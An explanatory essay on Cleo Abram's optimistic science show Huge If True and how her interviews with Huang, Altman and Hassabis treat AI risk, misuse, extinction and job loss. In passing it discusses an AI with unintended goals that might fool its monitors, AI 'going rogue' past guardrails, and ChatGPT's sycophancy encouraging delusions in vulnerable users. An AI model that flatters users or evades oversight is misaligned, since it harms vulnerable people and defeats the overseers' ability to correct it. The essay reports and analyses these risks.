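# Cleo Abram's Huge If True: its optimism and its treatment of AI risk

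## What is Huge If True, and why is it deliberately optimistic?

Huge If True is a YouTube show about science and technology by the American video journalist Cleo Abram. In each episode, Abram explains how one technology or discovery works and explores how it could make the future better. She launched the show in 2022, and by late November 2026 her channel had about 9.1 million subscribers and 3.4 billion views. She has covered supersonic planes, quantum computers, the Large Hadron Collider and the physics of curling stones. She also runs Huge Conversations, a companion series of long interviews with people who build influential technology. Her guests include three of the most powerful people in artificial intelligence: Jensen Huang of the chip designer NVIDIA, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

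Abram came to journalism from the business side. She joined Vox, a US news site known for its explainers, to develop new projects, and helped sell its series *Explained* to Netflix. In Levels' *Video content creation and maintaining journalistic integrity*, a podcast interview from the early days of Huge If True, she recalled being delighted by the sale for about five minutes, then sad that she would not make the series herself. She took night classes in editing, made videos for Vox in her spare time and pitched four episodes for the second season. Netflix approved one, and Vox made her a producer. In January 2022 she left to make Huge If True on her own.

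At first Abram aimed for one long video a month, of 15 to 20 minutes at most, with shorter clips drawn from the same research. The team has grown since then, and in February 2026 she told the comedian Trevor Noah, in What Now? with Trevor Noah's *Cleo Abram* (2026), that every episode has to explain something properly, be optimistic and look stunning. The optimism is deliberate because she requires it before the reporting starts. She begins with how a technology could go right and treats its dangers as problems to overcome.

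### The argument for optimism

Abram traces the idea to her frustration with the news. She told Noah that the "knee-jerk pessimism" she kept finding there stopped her from understanding what was happening and seeing how she could help. She then found an article in the New York Times archive from October 9, 1903, titled "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". As she retold it, the writer reasoned that because birds had taken thousands of years to evolve flight, humans would need millions, and the effort might be better spent on something else. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later, on December 17.

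It is a good story but weak evidence, because newspaper archives are full of failed predictions, including hopeful ones, and the article did not stop the Wrights. But Abram is mainly interested in what the article's readers missed. A conversation about why planes won't work lasts five minutes, while people who assume that planes will work can go on to discuss families living far apart, foreign travel and changes in world trade, as well as problems such as carbon emissions and the effects of tourism. Abram thinks people reach a technology's real problems only after assuming, for the sake of argument, that it will succeed.

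The second harm she sees is a kind of nihilism. Someone who hears about quantum computers only as a security threat, and never as a way to find new medicines and materials, has little reason to try to improve anything. Noah or his friend Eugene summarized this as pessimism coupled with helplessness. The three also discussed whether some pessimism can motivate people, since successful people often remember a teacher who told them they would never amount to anything. Their answer was that such people already had enough optimism to push back, and that the same remark defeats many others.

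Abram then turns to what a journalist can do about it, telling Levels, "We build what we can imagine." She made a similar point at the start of her January 2025 interview with Huang, according to the transcript in Sozai's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang’s Vision for the Future*: "when people see those better futures, they help build them." She told Noah that most people hear about a technology after a small group has settled how it will work. If more people understood AI early, she argued, more of them could help shape it, whereas people who have learned only to fear it are likely to stay away.

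This argument combines three claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that media coverage of technology dwells on what could go wrong. The second is that people give up when they see only bad futures and help when they see good ones. The third is that journalism should give people something to build as well as something to guard against. A reader could accept that the news is gloomy and still think that a reporter's job is to find out what is true, regardless of how it makes people feel.

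Abram's term "knee-jerk pessimism" covers both the person who thinks a technology will fail and the person who thinks it will succeed and do great harm. The story about flying machines rebuts only the first. Someone who warns that a technology will be dangerous because it will be powerful has already made the assumption that Abram asks for. This distinction matters for AI because the gravest warnings come from people who expect the technology to work extremely well.

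In the Levels interview, Abram called the reporting on abuses by technology companies accurate and said she supported it. She also wanted the rest of the "full meal," meaning work that explains why anyone wants a technology and what good could come of it. On that account, Huge If True supplements critical journalism and works poorly as a viewer's only source on technology.

### Is the news really so negative?

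The best evidence related to Abram's claim about the media concerns what readers click on. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used headline experiments from Upworthy, a website that became hugely popular in the 2010s with emotional, teasing headlines. Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for the same story, and the site showed them to visitors at random and recorded which drew the most clicks. The researchers obtained 22,743 of these experiments, run between January 2013 and April 2015, and fixed their hypotheses and methods before they saw the main data. After filtering, they had 12,448 experiments with 53,699 headlines, which had received more than 205 million views and about 2.8 million clicks.

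They then counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and estimated the effect of each on the click rate, adjusting for things like the headline's length and complexity. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These relative changes are small. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word added about three clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appeared.

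The results for particular emotions fit Abram's story less well. She objects largely to coverage that tells people to be scared of new technology, but Upworthy headlines with more fear words got fewer clicks, although the researchers had predicted more. Their predictions for sadness and joy held: sadness words raised clicks and joy words lowered them. Anger had no clear effect.

In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied 43,932 headlines from the same archive. They found that the effects of negativity and of language that makes group identities salient add together. This extends the earlier result but doesn't independently replicate it, since the headlines come from the same unusual website.

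There is decent evidence that publishers have an incentive to be negative, but that doesn't show that they act on it. In the sample that Robertson and colleagues studied, positive words were slightly more common than negative ones, at 2.83% of all words against 2.62%. The sample came from Upworthy, which marketed itself as a positive outlet and mostly covered people, politics and family life, so it provides little evidence about how newspapers cover quantum computers or AI. Abram's picture of technology coverage may well be right, but it rests on her experience as a reader and reporter. The click data can't support her claim about helplessness either, because Robertson and colleagues measured what people opened and expressly made no claim about how they felt, let alone what they did afterwards.

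The small size of the effect helps Abram in one respect, because a publisher who gives up a few clicks in 10,000 can still find a very large audience, as she has with her channel.

### What the show does with danger

About half an hour into the interview with Huang, the conversation turned to the news media's habit of concentrating on what could go wrong. Either Abram or Huang said that people should talk about what could go wrong in order to prevent it. Neither the Sozai transcript nor Voicenotes' *Jensen Huang's journey from GPUs to AI revolution* labels the speakers, but the response is plainly Abram's. She called it "the approach that we like to take on the show", described it as looking for "the big challenges so that we can overcome them", and then asked Huang what worried him.

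An episode about voting by phone, which Abram described to Noah, is a good example of the method. She began by asking why everyone doesn't simply vote on their phones, and encryption experts gave her strong reasons. Banks tolerate some online fraud because convenience earns them more than the fraud costs, but elections can't offset fraud that way, and foreign governments have strong motives to interfere. One expert pointed out that rain already keeps some voters at home, and that an attacker could get the same effect by slowing the login page in a few chosen districts, possibly without anyone ever noticing. Abram included these objections, then looked for people working on solutions and ended the episode by suggesting that the effort was worth it.

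This is a reasonable way to treat a hard engineering problem. It is less clear what Abram would do if the honest conclusion was that nobody should build the thing, or that nobody knew how to build it safely. Her three criteria leave no obvious room for that episode. She also told Levels that she tries to begin her reporting without any priors, which is hard to reconcile fully with a show that must end in optimism. The two are probably compatible because she can investigate with an open mind and then drop the stories that end badly. That would keep each episode honest but still give regular viewers a rosier picture than the evidence supports.

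With AI, "what could go wrong" covers several quite different things:

- **Misuse** is harm that people do with an AI system as their tool, for example by committing fraud or making a weapon.
- **Alignment** means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are.
- **Loss of control** is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.
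- **Superintelligence** is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It would make alignment harder to check and loss of control harder to reverse.

Abram's approach suits some of these better than others. Engineers can often find a fault, fix it and release a better version, and societies can learn to limit many kinds of misuse in a similar way. Loss of control is different because, by definition, it removes the chance to correct the mistake. People would have to solve that problem in advance, and an interviewer who took it seriously would want to know what happens if they don't.

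### Sponsors, access and independence

At the start of her interview with Huang, Abram said she would leave out company finances, his management style, regulation and politics. She said these subjects were important but that her audience could find good coverage of them elsewhere. She hoped instead that the two of them could "make a joint explainer video" about using technology to improve the future.

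That division of labour is sensible for a programme about how graphics chips work, but it is a drawback in one about AI, because regulation is one of the main ways a society might deal with the dangers. A host who makes a "joint" explainer with a chief executive also has a different job from a reporter who questions one, and the result can become promotional without anybody intending it.

Money and access both encourage the show's optimism. Abram told Levels that her "business model is sponsorships". Her channel description, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Cleo Abram*, calls the show "an antidote to the doom and gloom" and invites sponsors for individual episodes. In 2025 the electric racing series Formula E sponsored her to make documentaries about the science behind its sport. That June, when the channel had nearly 6 million subscribers, Semafor's *Professional optimist Cleo Abram on tech's bright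 future* (2025) introduced her as one of the world's most important technology journalists and previewed a discussion of how she handles conversations with "tech titans" such as Mark Zuckerberg and Huang. Executives like these can choose their interviewers, and they have an obvious reason to choose one who has already said she is an optimist.

Some of them have a direct stake in optimism too. Huang sells the chips that much of the AI industry runs on. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he urged Washington to stop letting "science fiction" about AI influence policy, warned that overreaction could slow adoption, and called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". This doesn't make him wrong, but when Abram invites him to describe a better future, she also gives him a very large audience for a position he is pressing on the government.

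Abram answers such worries partly by pointing to her independence. She said on What Now? with Trevor Noah that she did not pitch the show to a big media company because she did not want its incentives and constraints, or to lose control. She regards her three criteria as a counterweight to the pressure to make sensational videos, and says that her team and audience now notice when an episode doesn't feel right. These checks protect her from chasing outrage, but less so from flattering a guest, because a flattering interview can still be clear, optimistic and beautiful.

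The rest of her answer is about accuracy. She told Levels that for a typical video she reads as many as eight books, interviews three experts on background and finds another to speak on the record. She tells viewers that she isn't an expert and asks experts to comment. If a viewer points out an error, she pins the comment and issues a correction. The errors she cites are minor, such as a wrong unit conversion and a cave placed in the wrong country, and she told Noah in 2026 that she had never got the underlying point of a major story wrong. Sponsorship came up in the Levels interview as a scheduling matter, because releasing six episodes at once would make the income uneven.

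Noah's concern about this arrangement was that independent creators on YouTube are harder to hold to account than the BBC, because people who are angry with the BBC know where to find it. Abram agreed that creators with larger audiences than many media companies have to work out how to take responsibility for what they publish. She had earlier praised Vox for its serious corrections policy, but on her own channel she decides what needs correcting.

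Her fact-checking appears conscientious, but it only partly addresses the concern about promotion. Abram told Levels, "I can tell you a false story with a list of accurate facts," because a journalist also chooses which facts to put side by side. When a video leaves her too satisfied and nothing in it has challenged her, she becomes suspicious and checks its sources. Viewers could do the same with her interviews with chief executives, but checking sources would mostly reveal factual errors, such as a cave placed in the wrong country, and not the questions she decided not to ask.

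## How do its AI interviews treat safety, misuse and extinction?

Abram opens each of the three interviews by telling the guest what she won't ask about. She rules out company finances every time, and with Huang she also ruled out regulation and politics. In *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025), she told Altman that she would leave valuation, fundraising and the "AI talent wars" to others and take him on "time travel" trips into the futures he was trying to build. In *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, she ruled out company finances and Hassabis's management style. She had brought a stack of Jenga-style blocks, each representing a DeepMind project or model, for the two of them to build into an explainer.

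None of these rules excludes danger, and they leave more time for explanation. Viewers with no background hear Altman describe how a program that guesses the next word grew into one that can reason. But setting aside fundraising, as Abram did with Altman, leaves out something that affects safety. Hassabis told her that AI companies are locked in a "ferocious commercial pressure race", and how much that pressure leads a company to release a model early depends partly on its fundraising.

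Abram briefly raised regulation with Altman. She pointed out that the public elects the people who will regulate AI, asked what he wanted from everyone else, and invited his thoughts on federal rules. He compared AI companies to the early makers of transistors, who did something important but whom nobody now credits with shaping society. Abram summed up his request to the public as "build on it well", and they didn't return to federal rules.

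The three interviews are a small sample. They are good evidence of how Abram talks to AI executives, but much weaker evidence of how she would explain AI risk in an episode of her own. Social Discovery, a site that tracks video channels, listed ten of her videos from August 30, 2025 to May 25, 2026, and only the Hassabis interview, released on April 7, had AI in its title. The others covered subjects such as asteroids, Antarctica and the colossal squid. The Huge Conversations series began with an interview with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, *Meta's Vision for AR Glasses and the Future of Human Connection*, but it was mainly about a different technology.

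### Machines that mean well

In the Sozai transcript, Huang's answer about what worried him takes up about three minutes of an interview lasting just over an hour. He began with concerns he said everybody talks about: bias, toxic output, fake news and images, and hallucination, in which an AI confidently states falsehoods. He added impersonation, since a system that can pass for a human can also imitate a particular person. He thought these concerns were fairly clear and said many people were working on them.

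Huang then turned to malfunctions. A self-driving car built to drive well could still hurt somebody because a sensor broke or because it took a turn too aggressively. An AI might also break down just when it was needed to prevent some harm. He wanted engineers to surround AI with layers of protection like those in aviation, where a plane has three flight computers and two pilots, with air traffic controllers and other pilots watching over them.

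In both malfunctions Huang describes, the AI "wants to do the right thing" but fails because of its hardware or its execution. His answer doesn't cover an AI that works perfectly and pursues a goal nobody intended, which is the central worry in alignment research.

That gap weakens the remedy, because redundancy works best when the parts fail independently. Suppose one flight computer fails on one flight in a thousand. If three computers fail independently, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. But if the failures come from software they share, all three fail together on one flight in a thousand. Three copies of an AI with the same wrong goal would likewise agree. Huang's outside watchers are more promising, since a monitor built differently from the system it watches may catch that system's mistakes. Unlike a broken sensor, though, an AI with goals of its own might try to fool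 whatever is monitoring it.

Abram could have raised the idea of an AI with the wrong goals in her interview with Huang, since the idea was already old when the interview came out in January 2025. She went on to ask about the scientific and technological limits on computing.

Hassabis did eventually discuss loss of control. The episode opens with a clip of him saying there are two things to worry about, but the clip ends before he names them. Well into the interview, he told Abram that one was bad actors, whether individuals or states, who use the technology for harm. The other was AI "going rogue" as systems become more capable and start to complete whole tasks alone. Developers would have to specify goals clearly enough and build guardrails that the systems couldn't get around. Hassabis called this an incredibly hard technical challenge and said the problem was only three or four years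 away.

Abram followed with a good question about what people worry about too much and too little. Hassabis replied that the average person worried too little about these two dangers. He considered deepfakes and misinformation, which Google tries to counter with a watermark called SynthID, small by comparison. He wanted much more research on guardrails and international cooperation among the leading labs, government safety institutes and universities. This is the plainest warning in the three interviews, and Abram put part of it in the trailer.

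### Weapons and governments

Altman brought up biological threats without being asked about them. Abram had asked him to imagine that OpenAI's next model could discover new science, and to describe what would follow. He said some effects would be great, some scary and some bizarre. He gave curing disease as an example of a great effect, and people using such models to create "new biosecurity threats" as an example of a scary one. He then predicted that humanity would adapt to all of it very quickly.

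Abram answered, "I'm thinking about having kids," and they talked about parenting. Later Altman mentioned bioweapons again, as the kind of risk OpenAI had spent most of its time discussing. She didn't ask either time what prevents a customer from getting that sort of help, which seems like an ideal subject for a show about engineering challenges. She should also have challenged the prediction about adapting, because people can get used to a faster economy, but it's hard to see what getting used to engineered pandemics would mean.

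Abram deliberately raised AI risk with Hassabis, saying that real optimism includes thinking through how things can go wrong. She picked out the block for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the war game StarCraft II. She said that engineers in the videos cheer as it crushes human players, and that she had wondered what would happen if the war were real.

After a strong setup, Abram asked a softer question. She said she didn't want to discuss specific companies or terms of service, because the conversation should still be useful in ten years, and asked what Hassabis hoped governments would use AI for. He talked about public health, education, energy grids and how DeepMind had cut the energy used to cool data centers by 30%. He brought up hostile uses without being asked. A question about what he would refuse to let an army do with DeepMind's models would also have stayed useful for ten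 years.

### Flattery, delusions and the word "aligned"

Abram asked Altman for a mistake that would change how he worked. He named sycophancy, and called it the worst thing OpenAI had done in ChatGPT so far. The model had flattered its users too much, which most of them found merely annoying, but it was encouraging delusions in some people in "fragile mental states." Altman said this danger was on OpenAI's list, but wasn't the top risk or the one the company tested for most. He concluded that OpenAI needed a broader view of what might go wrong.

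This admission is useful because it shows a leading AI company preparing hardest for one danger and running into another. Abram returned to the subject and asked how OpenAI makes a model less of a "yes man". Altman said that its staff show the model examples of the responses they want, from which it picks up an overall personality. He also described users who begged for the old version because nobody in their lives had ever encouraged them. So the fix had a drawback, and he thought a milder form of encouragement might be worth keeping. Abram didn't find out how many people the flattery had harmed, or what OpenAI now tested before a release.

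She also asked Altman about a time when he had looked at his creation and thought, "What have we done?" He recalled talking with a researcher about scale. People were sending ChatGPT billions of messages a day, and one researcher could make a small tweak to how it talked to all of them. He called that an enormous amount of power for one individual. An employee with good intentions could shift the tone of billions of conversations, so this danger exists even without a criminal user or a rogue machine. When Abram asked what he thought next, he said they had discussed how to test and communicate such changes. He didn't describe the procedures or say who had to approve a change, and she moved on to the subject of flattery.

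Altman used the language of AI safety to answer a question that wasn't about safety. Abram said that winning the race and building the best future for the most people are different things, and asked him for a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning. He said that ChatGPT was "very aligned with you" because it tries to help people reach their own goals and doesn't try to keep them online all day or sell them things. When Abram pressed him for an example, he said OpenAI hadn't yet put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT.

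"Aligned" here means putting users' long-term interests ahead of quick growth. That is a decent commercial principle, but it is much narrower than what researchers mean by the word. A company can avoid making its product addictive and still not know how to control a system more capable than its staff. And a chatbot that perfectly served a user who wanted to build a weapon would endanger other people. Abram did not separate the two meanings, so a newcomer could easily have thought that OpenAI had alignment under control.

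Even in the narrow sense, the claim was soon in dispute. On August 26, 2025, less than three weeks after the interview came out, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. The alleged harm, involving a vulnerable user and an overly agreeable chatbot, is close to the one Altman had just described to Abram as a lesson learned.

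### The people who fear AI and build it

Abram raised extinction near the end of the Altman interview, in a question she said she hadn't planned to ask. During her research, she had noticed that some people who use AI tools and make them for others expect a useful future full of choice, while a second group, also building the technology, said "it's going to kill us all". She asked Altman what she was missing about the second group.

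Abram asked Altman about the psychology of the second camp, and he answered in psychological terms. He agreed that some people work 100 hours a week on the AI they fear. He said that if he believed what they did, he might live out his last days on a farm, campaign to stop AI or work more on safety, but he didn't think he would be trying to build it. He assumed they were sincere and guessed that they had "some psychological issue" he didn't understand. Then he asked Abram for her opinion.

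Abram said that she usually presses people for specifics, but that on this subject she hears the same few refrains. "I don't think we need to get into this on an optimistic show," she added, then briefly mentioned two of them. One was an AI that is given a task and over-accomplishes it. The other, which she had heard from Altman, was society coming to rely on AI so heavily that an AI is in effect president. She suggested that the people building AI may simply think it will be incredibly good 99% of the time and might be a disaster 1% of the time. Altman said he could totally understand that. He described the disaster as the world getting "wiped out" and said he could see why somebody would work to raise the 99% to 99.5%.

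Abram supplied the answer and Altman approved it. She offered the split as one possible account of what other people think. The figures are illustrative, and neither she nor Altman gave their own estimate.

With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the population of Germany. That number is an average over the possible outcomes, since in this example either everyone dies or nobody does. Raising the chance of survival from 99% to 99.5% halves the danger and reduces the expected loss by 40 million. Huang had held up airlines as the model for AI safety, but they would never accept a 1% chance of a crash on each flight. With roughly 100,000 airline flights a day worldwide, that rate would produce about a thousand crashes a day.

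The split also changes the question. Abram had asked about people who expect AI to kill us all, but she ended up explaining people who think that unlikely, such as someone who gives it a 1% chance. The conversation left out people in between, who might put the risk at 10% or 30%. It also left out a common reason for building AI despite such fears, which is that somebody will build it anyway and it had better be someone careful.

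Altman, whom Abram was interviewing, was himself an excellent case study. In a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an evil machine was less probable than one that didn't care about people and wiped them out while pursuing something else, which is close to the refrain that Abram mentioned and dropped. He co-founded OpenAI that December. In May 2023 he and Hassabis both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

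Abram raised neither document. Calling something the greatest threat to humanity is different from saying that it will certainly kill everyone, so Altman wasn't necessarily contradicting himself. He may also have changed his mind. But a viewer wouldn't learn from the interview that Altman, who struggled to empathize with builders who were frightened of AI, had issued such a warning in the year he helped found an AI company. Abram prepares carefully, and had collected questions for this interview from Huang and from Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, so the reason for the gap is probably the one she gave, that she hadn't planned to discuss extinction and didn't think the show was the place for it.

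### The slower path

Hassabis came closer to explaining why a worried person might build AI anyway. Abram reminded him that he had told the Guardian that, if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold", DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. She asked what the world had gained and lost when ChatGPT appeared and Google changed course.

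He told Abram that, ideally, the best scientists would have approached artificial general intelligence (AGI) through something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva. They would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next, which might have taken a decade or even two longer. In the meantime, narrow systems like AlphaFold, which do only one job, could have delivered new medicines, materials and sources of energy. This matters for Abram's case for optimism because he argued for delay while also promising most of what she hopes for from AI.

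Hassabis said it didn't happen because language turned out to be easier for machines than even optimists had expected, and because OpenAI released ChatGPT. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, then sped up development. He saw benefits in the faster path. Progress is quicker, the public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the labs, and society gets used to AI in steps. Developers also learn things from millions of users that no in-house test would reveal. He described himself as a pragmatic engineer who has to deal with the world as he finds it.

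The point about testing is the most debatable of these. Users exposed ChatGPT's flattery in time for OpenAI to fix it, but developers might not get a second try with a system that had gone rogue.

Hassabis said that the slower, more careful route made the most sense, and that the danger of AI going rogue was three or four years off. Abram said she wanted to come back to his concerns and how he weighed the trade-off, then turned to the block for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and a long discussion of machine creativity. She did return to his concerns, asking about governments and what people worry about too little, but not to the slower route. She asked him what humans can do that AI can't, but skipped the obvious follow-up of whether he would take the slower route now if his competitors agreed to it, and what Google would do if the guardrails weren't ready in time.

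## What does the show say about job loss and the benefits of AI?

Abram pressed Altman harder about jobs than about extinction. She asked him to imagine them both graduating from college in 2035, and said some AI leaders expected AI to replace half the entry-level white-collar workforce within five years. Altman replied that a graduate that year could be leaving to explore the solar system by spaceship, in a job so exciting that they would pity people who had to do boring old work. Abram then asked the same question about 2030.

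The forecast came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published ten weeks before the Altman interview, Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Abram didn't name him, and she changed "could" to "will", which made his warning sound like a settled prediction.

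Altman agreed that some classes of jobs would disappear completely, but he thought young people were the best at adapting. He worried more about a 62-year-old who doesn't want to retrain. He said that if he were 22 and graduating, he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history", because one person with AI tools could probably now build a company worth more than a billion dollars. Job loss didn't come up in Abram's 2026 interview with Hassabis, but he gave a similar answer when she asked how optimistic viewers could take part in the future. He said a kid could probably start a multibillion-dollar business with these tools.

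A one-person company is a real opportunity for the few people who manage to build one, but it creates no jobs for anyone else. Most graduates need to know whether somebody will hire them, and Altman says little about that in his answer.

### Cleaning up the mess

Later, Abram compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which produced modern medicine and mass production but was extremely hard for many people for about 100 years. She had heard that AI would be "10 times bigger and 10 times faster". If everything went the way Altman hoped, she asked, "who still gets hurt in the meantime?"

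This is probably the best question in the three interviews, because it is about what people would lose if the technology succeeds. Altman said he didn't really know what the transition would feel like. He trusted people to find new things to do and expected society's inertia to slow the change, but he also said nobody knew how fast it could go.

Abram then suggested that every "big leap creates a mess" that people have to clean up. As she understood it, the first industrial revolution damaged public health so badly that it led to modern sanitation, and the poor working conditions of the second led to protections for workers. She asked Altman which specific public interventions could reduce the mess ahead of time.

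Her examples support only part of this argument. In both, the remedy came because conditions had become terrible, which was too late for many of the people who had suffered first. Abram was asking for remedies that start before the harm, and neither example contains one. Her theory also assumes that people will still be able to fix things afterwards. That seems a fair assumption about unemployment, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Protections for workers cost money, and the people who would pay have a reason to resist.

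Altman warned that he was speculating and wasn't an economist. He said the social contract might have to change, or capitalism might cope as it has before. He thought society would probably have to decide how to share access to AI computing power, which might be the most important resource of the future. He thought it best to make that computing power as abundant and cheap as possible, because otherwise he could imagine literal wars over it.

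That gives Abram a direction but hardly an intervention, because Altman didn't say who would provide the computing power, who would pay for it or what would trigger the policy. It also isn't obvious how it would help his 62-year-old. A laid-off bookkeeper with cheap AI would still have to find something to sell, and would be competing with everyone else who has the same AI. A government could give each person a share of computing power to rent out, which would work like a basic income, but each share would be worth less as computing became more abundant. Altman's remedy is also his business plan, since he had already told Abram that he expected to spend most of his attention on building computing capacity. Abram moved on to what the public could do.

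More specific proposals existed. Amodei, for example, had suggested to Axios a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue that AI companies earn when people use their models, with the government redistributing the money raised. Axios wrote that the tax could eventually raise trillions of dollars. At 3%, raising $1 trillion would take about $33 trillion of revenue, roughly the annual output of the United States, so the tax would pay for a large safety net only if AI companies came to dominate the economy. Still, Amodei had named a rate and who would pay it, and Abram could have asked Altman whether OpenAI would accept the tax.

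In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards says she isn't worried that AI will create a permanently idle class, but argues that the US government should fix the social safety net anyway. Her answer fits Abram's request well and depends less on forecasts, because a better safety net would help people who lose their jobs whatever the cause.

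### Huang's superhuman colleagues

Huang was far more reassuring. In the Sozai transcript, Abram asked how viewers should prepare, and he answered that AI would become superhuman at some things within the next decade. He said he knew exactly how that would feel because he was already surrounded by thousands of people who did their jobs far better than he could. This had never made him think he was "no longer necessary" and had given him the confidence to attempt more ambitious things. He also urged everyone to get an AI tutor right away. Abram didn't challenge the comparison and asked him about the hardware he had brought.

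The comparison leaves out that Huang is the boss. NVIDIA's engineers work toward goals he sets, and when they get better at their jobs, he and his company gain. A junior programmer competes with an AI that writes programs, because an employer can use either for the same work. The programmer's position is closer to that of an NVIDIA engineer who learns that the company can get equally good work for a fraction of the salary.

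AI might still turn many workers into something like managers who direct software. In May 2026, Amodei described how this could happen, in remarks quoted in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their day and makes them about ten times as productive. But everyone stays employed only if customers want about ten times as much work. They may well want that much more software, whereas a company won't file ten times as many tax returns because its accountants have become faster.

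Some evidence from customer support is discouraging. Clara Shih, a former Meta executive who now runs a nonprofit for entry-level workers, once believed that automating routine support work would free people for higher-order tasks. She told the newsletter Platformer that this had "primarily not been true". This is one executive's judgment about one kind of work, but she was describing her own products and had good reason to prefer a more favorable conclusion.

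### What has happened to jobs so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence about young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same US firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do.

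Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employ 19% fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

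The payroll figures seem to contradict Altman's view that the young have less to worry about, but they measure only how many people have jobs. Altman was partly talking about how well people recover from losing one. A 62-year-old may be less likely than a younger worker to lose a job to AI but find it much harder to recover if it happens.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also can't establish that AI caused the gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they argue that rising interest rates don't explain it well, because it kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms.

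Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for harm to graduates' employment in a national survey and didn't find it. They studied 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates are looking for work. Unemployment hadn't spiked compared with the previous four summers, and it hadn't risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively searching made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still hadn't increased significantly in 2026.

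Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and manages a shop instead isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. If AI had already hurt hiring in 2024 and 2025, comparing 2026 with those years would also understate the effect. Most plausibly, young people are finding it harder to enter certain occupations, probably in part because of AI, while the labor market as a whole is holding up.

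Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so it hasn't failed yet, but US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, well below 10%. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market, although hiring of young people had slowed in jobs exposed to AI. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei sounded calmer in May, then warned in June that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

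In May 2026, Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" because he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Retracts AI Job Cut Prediction*. *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (Small, 2026) adds that he had underestimated the human part of employment. Entry-level workers are the group he had told Abram to worry about less. Her viewers heard about the luckiest kid in history, but they did not hear that Altman expected many entry-level jobs to disappear soon.

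National figures on productivity and income are harder to interpret. If companies were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, output per hour should grow unusually fast, and pay should shrink as a share of national income. But output per hour also rises when AI helps people do more in their existing jobs.

AI could also reduce labor's share without replacing anyone, by creating large profits for companies selling chips and computing power. EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), an interview with the economist Jed Kolko, describes AI's effects as visible in stock prices, investment and electricity demand but not much in labor markets. Profits can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Neither national figure separates these explanations, so the figures don't show whether Amodei or Huang is right.

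### Cures and discoveries

The benefits Abram's guests offer in return are mostly medical. Hassabis has the strongest case because AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, already works. Finding the shape of one protein used to take years and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hassabis told Abram that during a 2021 meeting he realized AlphaFold was fast enough, at about ten seconds per protein, for DeepMind to predict the shapes of all 200 million proteins known to science and give the results away. At that speed, 63 machines could finish in about a year. More than 3 million scientists now use AlphaFold, including researchers working on malaria and other diseases that attract little money from drug companies.

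Abram asked Hassabis for an example of a drug whose development AlphaFold had sped up and that patients could now take, saying she had struggled to find one. He didn't have one either, but he said some drugs were in clinical trials and that he hoped to see dozens within a few years. He described his favorite result, the structure of the nuclear pore complex (the gateway into a cell's nucleus), as fundamental biology. Abram got a more accurate picture by asking for a specific drug than she would have by asking whether AI will transform medicine.

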